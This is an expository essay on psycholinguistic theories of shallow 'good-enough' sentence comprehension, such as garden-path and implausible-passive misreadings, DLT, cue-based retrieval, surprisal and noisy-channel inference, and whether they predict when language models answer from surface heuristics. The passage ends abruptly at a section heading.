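# Predicting when language models read by shallow heuristics, using theories of limited human comprehension

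## How people and language models take shortcuts in reading

Good-enough processing is the view, in the psychology of language, that people interpret a sentence only in as much detail as the task seems to need. For example, many people who read "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" come away believing that the man hunted the deer. That is the plausible reading, but the sentence's structure does not allow it. "The deer" has to be the subject of "ran", which leaves "hunted" without an object. The sentence means only that the deer ran into the woods while the man was hunting something unspecified.

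Someone who reads "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" can wrongly conclude that the man hunted the deer without using any grammar, because men hunt deer and the words "hunted the deer" appear together. A shallow heuristic is a rule for answering from such surface cues (plausibility, word order, word overlap, familiar phrasing) without working out the sentence's structure. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, sometimes answer this way too. Psycholinguists have long had theories of when people take these shortcuts, and many of the theories attribute them to limits of memory and attention. Machine-learning researchers discovered their own systems' shortcuts independently and explained them differently. If the human theories also apply to language models, they could help predict which texts a model will misread.

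### Misreadings that outlast the garden path

The hunting sentence is a garden-path sentence because its opening suggests a structure that later words rule out. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) looked for partial recovery from such sentences. Most researchers had assumed that a reader either repaired the first analysis completely or failed to understand the sentence. Thirty-six undergraduates read 42 test sentences at their own pace, mixed in with 92 others. After each sentence, they answered a question such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The correct answer for the test sentences was always no.

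In some versions of the sentence the deer ran into the woods, and in others it paced in the zoo, where it was unlikely to be hunted. A control version gave "hunted" its own object, as in "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods." Students wrongly answered yes after 36.1 per cent of the garden paths with a plausible misreading, 21.2 per cent of those with an implausible one, and 13.5 per cent of the controls. After the plausible garden paths, their confidence in wrong answers averaged about 3.2 out of 4, much the same as in right ones, which suggests they did not think they were guessing.

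In a further experiment, 24 students answered questions about the main clause (did the deer run into the woods?) wrongly only 9.4 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent for questions about the hunting clause. This showed that they had understood part of the sentence. They recognised that the deer ran, but often still believed that it was the animal being hunted.

Readers could reasonably suppose that a man hunting near a deer is hunting the deer, whatever the syntax. Christianson and colleagues tested whether this inference explained the wrong answers by swapping the clauses, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which invites the same guess without the misleading syntax. Students still answered yes, the man hunted the deer, 49.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 per cent after the garden-path order, so ordinary inference could account for most of the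 wrong answers on these sentences.

The stronger evidence comes from verbs like "dress". When "dressed" has no object, it can only mean that Anna dressed herself, so readers have no reason to infer that she dressed the baby. Yet after sentences like "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", participants answered that she dressed the baby 65.6 per cent of the time. With the clauses swapped, the figure dropped to 12.5 per cent. The experiment had only 16 participants and 12 sentences with such verbs, but a difference of 53 percentage points is hard to explain by inference.

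### Implausible passives

Fernanda Ferreira's *The Misinterpretation of Noncanonical Sentences* (2003) used short, unambiguous sentences instead of garden paths, which are odd enough that one might expect people to stumble over them. Participants listened to each sentence and then named either the "do-er" or the "acted-on". Some sentences put the agent first, as English usually does ("The dog bit the man"), and others put it last, as in the passive "The man was bitten by the dog". Each kind came in plausible and implausible versions.

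In *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*, Cutter, Paterson and Filik summarise accuracy across Ferreira's three experiments. Accuracy was about 96 per cent for agent-first sentences, whether or not they were plausible. For agent-last sentences, it was about 86 per cent when they were plausible and 72 per cent when they were implausible. The plausibility gap, which is accuracy on plausible sentences minus accuracy on implausible sentences of the same structure, was therefore about 14 points for the unusual agent-last order and close to zero for the usual agent-first order.

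Ferreira explained the pattern with two heuristics. In one, listeners take the first noun as the agent and the next as the thing acted on. In the other, they choose whichever arrangement of the words best fits their knowledge of the world. A simple model had to include both heuristics to fit her data, with more weight on word order. Rarity of the construction did not explain the errors, because people understood sentences like "It was the dog that bit the man" as well as plain active ones, even though the construction is uncommon. Her account also included full syntactic analysis, since listeners were right most of the time even on the hardest items.

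Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010) replicated the main effects in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, using data from 72 people and 24 of the original sentences. On questions about the agent, accuracy was 90 per cent for plausible passives and 74 per cent for implausible ones such as "The angler was caught by the fish". For actives, it was over 99 per cent for plausible sentences and 91 per cent for implausible ones. Plausibility therefore mattered for actives too, and the effect was no longer significantly larger in passives, as Ferreira had found it to be. Plausibility had no reliable effect on accuracy for questions about the patient.

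Researchers disagree about whether these errors happen during reading. Bader and Meng (2018) argued that people first understand the sentence correctly and go wrong later, when they have to answer a question from a fragile memory of it. Their German participants judged the plausibility of such sentences accurately, which people who had reversed the roles should not be able to do. Cutter and colleagues tested for the misreading without asking about it. They had 60 younger and 60 older adults read "It was the king that was executed by the peasant", followed by a sentence in which either the peasant or the king rode home. Readers who had swapped the roles should not have been surprised that the king rode home. Reading times showed no sign that either age group had swapped them.

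Paolazzi, Grillo and colleagues (2019), in *Passives are not hard to interpret but hard to remember*, likewise found that people read passives faster than actives in all four experiments, yet made more mistakes when asked who did what. Burnsky and Staub argue for the opposing view in *Cloze completions reveal misinterpretation of noncanonical sentences*. They responded to Bader and Meng's challenge with two experiments in which people completed unfinished sentences, so any misinterpretation could not be caused by a question about a remembered sentence.

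People clearly make these errors, but researchers disagree about which theory explains them. One theory attributes them to the effort of building a sentence's structure, and the other to how people retrieve words from memory. The two may lead to different predictions for a system, such as a language model, whose memory works differently from a person's.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

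Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002), in *Good enough representations in language comprehension*, drew three general claims from misreadings of both kinds: people leave ambiguities unresolved, they use heuristics in place of a full syntactic analysis, and they process a sentence deeply only if the task requires it. Ferreira and Patson (2007), in *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension*, reasoned that a listener usually has to produce a suitable reply quickly and hardly ever has to prove that he understood every detail. For example, most people say two when asked "How many of each type of animal did Moses take on the ark?" They recognize the story but don't notice that the man was Noah.

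The idea has often been cited but rarely tested. By November 2022, the 2002 article had 531 citations, mostly in works that mentioned it as background or used it to explain a surprising result. By a strict count, only 21 of the citing works directly tested one of its claims on healthy adults.

Results on unresolved ambiguity are mixed. Swets and colleagues (2008) used sentences like "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated", where "who" could refer to either woman. People read these faster than versions in which the pronoun showed who was meant, as if they had not tried to resolve the ambiguity. Logačev and Vasishth (2016) fitted formal models to the same data and concluded that readers rarely, if ever, leave the ambiguity unresolved. Qian and colleagues (2018) recorded brain responses to garden-path sentences and found that the usual sign of reanalysis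 was equally large whether people later answered correctly or incorrectly. This is hard to explain if wrong answers come from skipped effort. Some ambiguities do seem to stay unresolved for some readers, but it is unclear which ones.

The claim about heuristics has the least settled support. There is good evidence for the rule that the first noun is the agent, but researchers have no agreed list of other heuristics. Without one, they can easily attribute almost any error to some heuristic after the fact.

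The claim that the task affects how deeply people read has fared better. Swets and colleagues found that people read ambiguous sentences faster than unambiguous ones only when they expected superficial questions. Sturt and colleagues (2004) changed a word between two showings of a text, and people were more likely to miss the change when the new word was close in meaning (beer for cider) and out of the sentence's focus. But Bader and Meng found that people answered plausibility questions correctly and role questions wrongly about the same sentence, although both answers depend on the same analysis. The theory lacks a measure of how much depth a task demands that is independent of the results.

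### Shortcuts in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers met a different form of the problem when systems scored well on a test set but failed on examples that a person would find no harder. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) gave this the general name "shortcut learning", in which a network learns a decision rule that works on the standard test but fails under other conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and miss a cow on a beach.

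The best-known case in language is HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019 in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It tests natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. McCoy and his colleagues suspected that systems were using three heuristics, and for each one they wrote sentence pairs on which it gives the wrong answer.

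A system using the word-overlap heuristic accepts any conclusion made up of words from the first sentence, so it takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to imply "The doctor paid the actor". With the subsequence heuristic, it accepts any unbroken run of words from the first sentence, so it takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to imply "The actor danced". With the constituent heuristic, it accepts any complete grammatical unit of the first sentence, so it takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to imply "The artist slept". Systems trained on a standard collection of inference problems did well on new problems from that collection, but mostly scored far below chance (50 per cent) on the HANS pairs where the heuristics fail.

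These systems were small classifiers, each trained for one task, and the most capable was a version of BERT with about 110 million parameters. We can't infer from their scores how a present-day language model reads. The explanation for their errors, which doesn't involve memory or effort, has held up better. In the training data, pairs that fit the heuristics far outnumbered pairs that broke them, so a system could lower its error by learning the heuristics. When the researchers added HANS-like examples to the training data, performance improved sharply.

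One difficulty in applying theories of human comprehension to language models is that the same mistake could have quite different causes in each. Ferreira's listeners got sentences like "The doctor was paid by the actor" wrong, although plausibility favours neither reading of this one. A person might misread it because full analysis takes time and attention, while a network might misread it because a simple rule nearly always worked in training. If the causes differ, the conditions that lead to the mistake may differ too.

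### What a language model does with a text

A language model generates text by predicting the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the tokens that came next in a vast body of writing. This biases its output toward familiar phrasing and likely events.

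The model uses attention to make each prediction. It scores each earlier word for relevance to the word it is processing, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines information from the earlier words in proportion to those weights. It repeats this many times in successive layers. The text it can draw on is its context window. In the standard design, every earlier word in the window stays available, whereas a person who has read a long paragraph has forgotten most of its exact wording. The model can still put too little weight on the word that matters, or too much on a similar one.

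Many current models also work through a problem in writing before answering, producing text called reasoning tokens. This text becomes part of the context for later predictions. A model can use it to identify the subject of each verb before it says who hunted what, much as a careful reader goes back over a sentence. Depth of processing therefore depends partly on how long the model reasons, which people can measure and often set.

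### What counts as substitution

Substitution means answering from a shallow heuristic when the task requires a structural reading. Whether an answer is right or wrong is not enough to show that substitution occurred or to rule it out. Someone who ignores grammar will still correctly say that the dog did the biting in "The man was bitten by the dog." Researchers can detect substitution only when the heuristic and the structure lead to different answers, so they build implausible sentences and compare them with plausible ones.

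Taking a shortcut differs from ignorance, because the reader is able to do the analysis. The students who said that Anna had dressed the baby got such sentences right seven times in eight when the clauses were swapped, so they knew how the verb works. It also differs from random error, which should not favour the plausible reading. Christianson, Luke and Ferreira found indirect evidence that people do favour it. After each test sentence, their participants described a drawing, and people tend to reuse a structure they have just heard. After implausible sentences, the tendency reversed, and participants produced more passive descriptions after actives than after passives, as though they had turned the sentence round to make sense of it. The effect was small (passives made up only a few per cent of all descriptions) and was unrelated to whether the person had answered the question correctly.

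Sensible inference is harder to separate from misreading. Speakers sometimes make slips, such as Ferreira and Patson's example "I left the briefcase in my cigar". A listener who takes this to mean that the cigar was left in the briefcase has understood the speaker, and formal accounts treat such repairs as rational. The repair correctly answers a question about what the speaker meant, but it is substitution if the question is what the sentence states. A bare yes-or-no question often doesn't specify which is being asked, so some answers that experimenters have counted as misreadings may be about what the speaker meant.

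None of this yet shows when to expect misreadings. Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro left it to future work to identify when processing is merely good enough. Chantavarin (2021) made some progress in *Examining The Competing Interpretations Hypothesis in the Comprehension of Noncanonical Structures*, finding that people misread passives more often as the wrong reading became more plausible, but only when it was more plausible than what the sentence stated. Researchers can check whether a sentence meets this condition before running a test.

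To be useful for language models, a theory of human comprehension would have to predict which inputs will cause substitution, and do so better than simple predictors such as sentence length. Longer sentences often cause more errors, but in the experiments of Christianson and colleagues the effect of two extra words depended on the order of the clauses. Readers answered wrongly 73.3 per cent of the time after "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor", against 50.8 per cent after the version with "the brown and juicy steak", which is two words shorter. When the clauses were swapped, the same two words made a difference of only 3.3 points. Length alone would not predict this pattern. The experimenters expected it because the early noun commits the reader to the wrong analysis for longer.

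## Theories of limited human comprehension and what each predicts

Most theories of sentence comprehension predict how long people will spend on each word. Substitution concerns what people believe after reading the sentence, and reading times don't always indicate this. Paolazzi and colleagues' participants, for example, read passives quickly but misremembered them. A theory of misreading predicts wrong answers directly, whereas a theory of difficulty predicts slow reading and needs a further assumption to predict wrong answers, such as that people use a shallow heuristic when a structure is too hard to build.

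Dependency Locality Theory, which counts the links between words, and lossy-context surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is to a forgetful reader, both predict difficulty. Noisy-channel inference, in which readers correct probable errors in the text, predicts misreading. Cue-based retrieval, in which readers look up earlier words in memory by their features, predicts both delays and mistakes.

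### Dependency Locality Theory

The psycholinguist Edward Gibson proposed Dependency Locality Theory (DLT) in 1998 and revised it in 2000. The theory separates two demands on memory, integration and storage, which Gibson (2004) described in the lecture *Resource use and sentence comprehension*. Integration connects a new word to the sentence so far, such as a verb to its subject. Storage keeps track of what is still needed to complete the sentence.

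Integrating a verb with a distant subject takes effort because the reader first has to reactivate the subject. Gibson suggested that this might be hard because the memory of the subject fades while the reader processes other words, or because similar words in between interfere with it.

Grodner and Gibson (2005), in *Consequences of the Serial Nature of Linguistic Input for Sentenial Complexity*, measured the length of a link between words by counting new discourse referents, which are the people, things and events that a text introduces. A noun that introduces a referent adds one unit of processing difficulty. A verb or preposition adds one unit for each new referent between it and the word it connects to, and a verb adds another for its own event.

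Storage cost is the number of further words, or syntactic heads, that the reader needs to complete the sentence grammatically. After an opening "The", the reader needs a noun and a verb, so the storage cost is two. The count includes gaps, the silent positions where a word such as "who" belongs. In "who the photographer sent", the gap comes after "sent", where the object would normally be.

Grodner and Gibson compared two sentences made of the same words. The reporter sends the photographer in the sentence with a subject relative clause, and the photographer sends the reporter in the one with an object relative clause. The integration costs in the table are theirs, and the storage costs follow from Gibson's definition.

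| Subject relative | Integration | Storage | Object relative | Integration | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 2 | The | 0 | 2 |
| reporter | 1 | 1 | reporter | 1 | 1 |
| who | 0 | 3 | who | 0 | 3 |
| sent | 1 | 2 | the | 0 | 4 |
| the | 0 | 2 | photographer | 1 | 3 |
| photographer | 1 | 1 | sent | 3 | 1 |
| to | 1 | 2 | to | 0 | 2 |
| the | 0 | 2 | the | 0 | 2 |
| editor | 1 | 1 | editor | 1 | 1 |
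| hoped | 4 | 0 | hoped | 4 | 0 |
| for | 0 | 1 | for | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | a | 0 | 1 |
| story | 1 | 0 | story | 1 | 0 |

"Sent" requires three units in the object relative because the reader must link it to two earlier nouns. The link to its subject, the photographer, spans one new referent (the sending), and the link to its object, the reporter, spans two (the photographer and the sending). "Hoped" requires four units in both sentences because the link to its subject, the reporter, spans four new referents (the photographer, the editor, the sending and the hoping).

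Storage cost peaks earlier, at the second "the" of the object relative, where the reader still needs a noun, two verbs and a gap. The two halves of the theory therefore predict difficulty in different places, although both predict that the object relative is harder.

Theories based on experience also predict that object relatives are harder, because their word order departs from the usual English order of subject, verb and object. These theories place the difficulty at "the photographer", where the unusual order becomes apparent, and predict that "sent" is easy because a verb is very likely by then. Integration cost instead places the difficulty at "sent". In Grodner and Gibson's first experiment, people read such sentences one word at a time, and Gibson reports that integration cost accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in reading times. A second experiment used a wider range of costs,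 up to seven units at "supervised" in "The administrator who the nurse who was from the clinic supervised scolded the medic", and integration cost accounted for 61 per cent of the variation across words.

DLT also predicts differences in difficulty between sentences of the same length. One example is the pair "The fact that the employee who the manager hired stole supplies worried the executive" and "The executive who the fact that the employee stole supplies worried hired the manager". Both use the same 14 words, and both nest one clause inside another within the main sentence. Gibson classed sentences of the first type as difficult but possible to process, and those of the second type as impossible. By the counting rule, integration cost peaks at "worried" in both sentences, at six units in the first and nine in the second. In the second sentence, the reader has to connect "worried" to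 both a distant subject and a distant object.

The theory measures distance in new referents rather than words, so the pronoun "you" adds no distance, because the reader already knows who it refers to. The theory therefore also correctly predicts that people find "The reporter who the senator who you met attacked disliked the editor" easier than the same sentence with "the professor" in place of "you".

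Evidence from ordinary texts is less favourable to integration cost. In *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension*, Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox (2026) point out that several studies of natural reading found that integration cost had no effect, or even that people read faster where it was high. Controlled experiments in English, Japanese, Slovenian and Spanish support storage cost. In one English experiment that Gibson describes, people read "the company planned a layoff" fastest when they were waiting for no further verb, more slowly when waiting for one, and most slowly when waiting for two.

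In Gibson's dependency locality theory (DLT), storage slows reading because it draws on the same limited resources as integration. DLT can identify sentences on which people are likely to abandon a full analysis, but it doesn't specify the heuristics that determine which wrong answer they then give.

### Cue-based retrieval

Richard Lewis and Shravan Vasishth objected that DLT quantifies the difficulty of connecting words without describing the memory processes that connect them. They described those processes in *An Activation-Based Model of Sentence Processing as Skilled Memory Retrieval* (2005). They built their model in ACT-R, a general computer model of human thought, so most of its assumptions came from research on memory rather than on language.

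In their model, a reader has only a few buffers, each holding a single item, so almost everything read earlier in the sentence is outside them. When a new word arrives, the reader looks it up in a mental dictionary and works out what sort of earlier phrase it should attach to. The reader then searches memory with a set of cues, such as "singular" or "subject", retrieves one item, and attaches the new word to it.

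Each item in memory is a bundle of features with a level of activation, and the most active item is the easiest to retrieve. Four equations determine how active an item is and how long it takes to retrieve:

- Base activation: B = ln(Σ t^−d), where the sum runs over the item's earlier uses, t is the time since each use, and d is the rate of decay, set at 0.5.
- Total activation: A = B + Σ W × S, where the sum runs over the cues that match the item. The weights W add up to one across all the cues in the search.
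- Strength of a cue: S = 1.5 − ln(fan), where the fan is the number of items in memory that match the cue.
- Retrieval time: T = 0.14 × e^−A, in seconds.

The first equation produces decay, since an item loses activation over time. The third produces interference, since a cue that matches several items is less help in retrieving each one.

In one example, a reader reaches "complained" in "The plumber who fixed the boiler complained" and searches for an animate subject. The reader met "plumber" two seconds ago and has not used it since, so its base activation is −0.35. The plumber is the only item that matches either cue, so both cues have their full strength of 1.5. Total activation is 1.15, and retrieval takes 44 milliseconds.

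If the sentence is instead "The plumber who trained the apprentice complained", with the apprentice mentioned one second ago, the cue "animate" matches two items and its strength drops to 0.81. The plumber's activation also falls to 0.81, and retrieval takes 62 milliseconds. The apprentice matches only one cue and has an activation of 0.40, so the reader still retrieves the right noun unless a large enough random fluctuation in activation brings back the apprentice.

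In "The plumber who the apprentice trained complained", both nouns are animate subjects. With the same timings, the plumber's activation is 0.46 and the apprentice's is 0.81, because the apprentice is more recent. The reader would conclude that the apprentice complained, unless another cue distinguished the two nouns, such as the plumber still lacking a verb. Word order offers little help, because Lewis, Vasishth and Van Dyke (2006) describe a memory from which readers can rapidly retrieve items but not their order.

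The theory thus predicts both delay and a specific misreading, in which the reader attaches a verb to a noun that resembles the right one. Plausibility matters only if the reader uses it as a cue in the search. For example, a reader searching for something that could complain will be misled by the apprentice but not by the boiler.

Lewis and Vasishth simulated five reading experiments, including both of Grodner and Gibson's, and their model accounted for between 76 and 91 per cent of the variation in reading times. They adjusted one scaling parameter, kept it fixed across the simulations, and left the others at their usual ACT-R values. These simulations test the theory's predictions about reading speed, so they give less support to its predictions about wrong attachments.

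For a sentence like "It was the lawyer who the businessman avoided at the party", interference predicts that people will have most trouble when the two nouns are of the same type, whether descriptions, names or pronouns. DLT's count of new referents instead predicts that descriptions will be hardest, then names, then pronouns, especially in the inner position. Gibson and colleagues tested all nine combinations of noun types and concluded that both ideas were partly right. The type of noun seemed to affect reading immediately, and similarity seemed to affect it later.

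### Lossy-context surprisal

Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, explains difficulty by prediction. Readers constantly form expectations about the next word, and a word is hard to the extent that it was improbable:

difficulty of a word ∝ −log p(word | context)

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of ten bits. As Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) note in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, the formula depends only on the word and its context and does not specify how the reader represents the sentence. It also assumes that the reader remembers the whole context.

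Futrell, Gibson and Levy (2020) dropped this last assumption in their theory of lossy-context surprisal. Their reader predicts the next word from an imperfect memory of the context. Since the memory may lose different words on different occasions, difficulty is an average over the possible memories:

difficulty of a word ∝ expected value of −log p(word | memory of the context)

Suppose the fragment "The professor who supervises Alex will" is followed by "teach", which has a probability of 1/8 for readers who remember "professor" and 1/64 for readers who have forgotten it. The surprisal of "teach" is three bits for readers who remember and six bits for those who have forgotten. If readers forget "professor" one time in three, the expected surprisal is 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4 bits, so the word is one bit harder than it would be if they always remembered. In the full theory, readers who have forgotten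 a word also use their knowledge of the language to guess what it was.

On this theory, distance makes comprehension harder because readers are more likely to have forgotten words that came much earlier. For this reason, Kajikawa and colleagues regard it as a generalisation of integration cost. The theory also predicts that forgetting a word hurts comprehension only if the word would have helped to predict what comes next.

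The theory also explains why English speakers often accept a sentence like "The reporter who the senator who Mary met ignored the president", even though it has three subjects and only two verbs. German speakers are less likely to accept the equivalent in German. A simple memory limit should affect both groups alike, so Futrell, Gibson and Levy attribute the difference to expectations. German relative clauses regularly end in a verb, so German speakers who have forgotten part of the sentence still have good reason to expect another one.

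Readers might also have some control over what they forget. Hahn and colleagues (2022) proposed a resource-rational version of the theory, in which readers make the best use of a limited capacity. As Cotterell (2026) explains in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, their model has a fixed amount of memory and retains the words that make later words as predictable as possible on average. Three experiments with people confirmed the model's predictions about center-embedded sentences, which differed sharply from those of ordinary surprisal.

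In *Syntactically-guided Information Maintenance in Sentence Comprehension*, Isono and Kajikawa (2026) argue that syntax guides people's choice of what to remember. In "The professor who supervises Alex will", for example, the most useful words to remember are "professor" and "will", because both connect to the verb that is still to come. "Who", "supervises" and "Alex" already have their places in the sentence structure and help little in predicting the next word.

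DLT's storage cost counts only the verbs a reader expects. Isono and Kajikawa reasoned that each noun still waiting for its verb also carries useful information, and that keeping it in memory should take some effort too, though less than expecting a verb. They tested this on Japanese, in which verbs come last and several nouns can precede the verb they share. In the Japanese for "The professor showed the student the book", the reader holds three nouns while expecting one verb. In the Japanese for "The professor said that the student thought that the book was fun", the reader holds three nouns while expecting three verbs. In the reading times of 424 people, reading was slower when there were more nouns to hold or more verbs to expect, and each expected verb had a larger effect than each additional noun.

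They also found a trade-off. People who slowed down more when there was more to remember benefited more from predictable words. Others apparently kept less in memory and read faster, which resembles good-enough processing. In English, however, Isono and Kajikawa found only an effect of the number of expected heads, and only when they analyzed just the content words.

Kajikawa and colleagues used a language model to estimate how much information a reader has to remember at each point in a sentence. They had BERT predict the rest of the sentence with an earlier word visible and then with that word hidden, and measured how much the predictions changed. The estimate is the sum of these changes for all the earlier words. Over a whole sentence, the total averaged 303 bits for doubly center-embedded sentences and 251 bits for versions without the nesting. Sentences with object relative clauses averaged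 171 bits, and those with subject relative clauses averaged 132.

The information measure correlated moderately with DLT's storage cost (r = 0.34) across about 13,000 English sentences. The two explained largely separate parts of people's reading times, so neither can replace the other as a predictor. Unlike storage cost, the information measure needs no grammatical annotation, so researchers could compute it for any text.

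### Is surprisal theory circular?

Ryan Cotterell, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, argues that surprisal theory predicts nothing until someone specifies whose probabilities it uses. He shows that for any pattern of difficulty, there is a language model whose surprisals match it. The model gives each possible next word with difficulty d a probability of e^−d, scaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

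Suppose that three possible next words have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. The recipe gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their surprisals, in natural logarithms, are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, which are the original difficulties minus a constant. The recipe would work equally well if the easiest and hardest words swapped difficulties. The proof requires only mild conditions, such as a limit on how hard it can be to reach the end of a sentence.

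In practice, researchers avoided this problem by taking their probabilities from a model trained to predict ordinary text. They had not chosen the model to fit reading times, so reading times could contradict the theory. The theory implied that models that predict text better should also predict reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2023) found that this held only up to a certain model size, beyond which the fit to reading times became worse. Cotterell concludes that the probabilities of text differ from those in readers' heads.

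The proposed remedy is to establish the reader's limits independently. If memory experiments determine how quickly people forget words, lossy-context surprisal can use that rate to predict reading times, and the prediction can turn out wrong. Cotterell accepts this reply in principle but considers the existing work incomplete. Hahn and colleagues derived their reader's memory from general principles, but took its word probabilities from GPT-2, an early language model, without a similar justification. Timkey and Linzen (2023) went further and built a memory limit into the network by giving it only one attention head, the component that retrieves information from earlier words. The network reproduced some of the interference effects that people show.

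Defenders of surprisal theory could also reply that no theory makes predictions by itself. Newton's second law, F = ma, is compatible with any motion until a separate law, such as gravitation, specifies the force. Cotterell answers that physicists fixed those laws in advance and applied them to new cases. They correctly inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. He finds recent work on surprisal closer to the search for Vulcan, a planet that astronomers proposed to explain Mercury's orbit and never found. For example, Yoshida and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on people's reading times for garden-path sentences until its surprisals reproduced the garden-path effect. The model still failed to reproduce the difference between subject and object relatives.

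Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object to treating different language models as equivalent sources of surprisal. They compared the small models GPT-2 and Pythia on words that people had supplied to finish sentences. The two models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92, but the probabilities of likely words rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia and changed sharply at the end in GPT-2. Close agreement between two models' surprisals is therefore weak evidence that they process a sentence in the same way.

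Applying these theories to the errors of language models can also be circular. A researcher who chooses a model's memory limit to match its mistakes has not predicted those mistakes. The researcher has to measure the limit separately, for example with a recall test, or estimate it from one set of sentences and then use it to predict errors on another.

### Noisy-channel inference

Noisy-channel inference treats repairs like that of "I left the briefcase in my cigar" as rational, because speakers, writers and readers all make errors. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) expressed the idea with Bayes' rule:

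P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(perceived | intended)

The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how likely anyone was to mean the candidate sentence. The second is the probability that the candidate would have turned into the perceived sentence. A reader multiplies the two for each candidate and compares the results.

Taken literally, "The mother gave the candle the daughter" means that the mother gave a daughter to a candle. Adding "to" before "the daughter" makes the sentence sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the literal meaning has a prior probability of 0.001 and the sensible one 0.999. Suppose also that a writer leaves out the "to" one time in a hundred, and that a writer who means the literal sentence nearly always writes it correctly.

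The sensible reading scores 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01, and the literal reading scores about 0.001. Dividing the first score by the sum of the two gives the sensible reading a probability of 91 per cent, so a reader who always followed the grammar would be wrong about the author's meaning nine times in ten in such cases.

"The ball kicked the girl" needs a larger repair. The reader has to suppose that two words are missing from "The ball was kicked by the girl". If the omissions are independent and each has a probability of 0.01, the probability of both is 0.0001. With the same priors as before, the repaired reading now scores about 0.0001 and the literal reading still scores about 0.001. The literal reading therefore has a probability of 91 per cent, although it is just as implausible as the literal reading of the candle sentence.

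The assumed error rate controls how much weight plausibility gets. If the literal reading has a prior of 0.001, the repaired reading has a probability of 9 per cent when the necessary error has a probability of 0.0001, 50 per cent when it is 0.001, and 91 per cent when it is 0.01. Readings of plausible sentences hardly change, because the literal reading is already the likely one. If people are asked what a sentence states and answer in proportion to these probabilities, the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences grows from about 9 percentage points to about 91 over this range.

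Four predictions follow, and Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi found support for each in experiments with people. Readers should repair a sentence more often when the repair needs fewer changes. They should repair a missing word more readily than an extra one, because a writer is more likely to drop a particular word from the few in a sentence than to insert a particular word from the whole vocabulary. They should make more repairs when the surrounding text is full of errors, and fewer when it often describes strange events. If the prior probability of the literal reading of the candle sentence rises from 0.001 to 0.1, as it might in a fairy tale, the probability of the repaired reading falls from 91 to 8 per cent.

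These predictions distinguish noisy-channel inference from a simple preference for plausible answers. Someone who ignored the grammar and chose the most likely event would treat the candle and the ball the same way. Implausible passives are harder for the theory to explain. To turn "The angler was caught by the fish" into "The angler caught the fish", the reader has to suppose that the writer mistakenly inserted "was" and "by", which should be very rare. Yet Christianson, Luke and Ferreira's participants misidentified the agent 26 per cent of the time. The theory can accommodate this if readers also allow for swapped nouns, or if some of the noise is in their own memory of the sentence.

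That flexibility raises the problem of circularity again. With a prior of 0.001 on the literal reading, an error probability of about 0.00035 yields 26 per cent, but researchers could have matched any other result by choosing a different error probability. The theory becomes testable when researchers estimate the error rate from one type of sentence and use it to predict results for another, or when they change the number of errors in the surrounding text and predict the direction of the effect.

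### Predictions for a reader with a perfect memory

Predictions that depend on forgetting may not apply to a language model that can consult its whole context window. If memory preserves the entire context, lossy-context surprisal reduces to ordinary surprisal. It still predicts difficulty with rare words and unusual phrasing, but no extra difficulty when the relevant context is far back. In the resource-rational version, a reader that can store everything doesn't have to choose what to keep, though it could face a similar choice if its attention were limited.

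DLT's prediction for language models depends on why distance between related words makes them harder to connect, which Gibson left open. If earlier words are hard to reactivate because they fade from memory, the difficulty should disappear when nothing fades. If similar words in between interfere, some of the difficulty should remain, and the number of those words would matter more than the distance itself.

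Cue-based retrieval has separate terms for decay and interference, so it gives a clearer answer. Without decay, "plumber" and "apprentice" would keep the same base activation however long ago the reader had read them. But the cue "animate" would still match both nouns, making it weaker than if it matched only one. A reader, or a language model's attention, could therefore retrieve the wrong word even if every word were stored.

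Noisy-channel inference doesn't require forgetting, because a reader who can see every word of the candle sentence still has to decide whether the writer left one out. For such a reader, similar nouns and implausible statements should cause more trouble than distance. Experimenters can vary these three factors separately by putting neutral words between a subject and its verb, adding nouns that resemble the subject, or reversing the roles so that the sentence describes an unlikely event.

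| Theory | Inputs on which a reader should fail | Kind of error | Does the prediction survive in a reader that keeps every word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLT | Long links that span many new referents; nested clauses that leave several verbs outstanding | Slow reading; a wrong answer only if the reader gives up on the structure | Only so far as interference, and not fading, makes distance costly |
| Cue-based retrieval | Several earlier words that share the features the reader is searching for | Slow retrieval, or attaching a verb to a similar but wrong noun | Yes for interference, no for decay |
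| Lossy-context surprisal | Words that are predictable only from distant context; nested structures that are rare in the language | Slow reading; failing to notice that a verb is missing | No; it reduces to ordinary surprisal |
| Resource-rational version | Sentences that depend on an earlier word which seemed unlikely to be useful | Slow reading; expectations based on the words the reader kept | No, unless attention is limited in the way that memory was |
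| Noisy-channel inference | Implausible sentences that are one small change away from plausible ones, especially in texts full of errors | Answering from the plausible reading instead of the literal one | Yes |

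## Whether language models have memory limits like human ones

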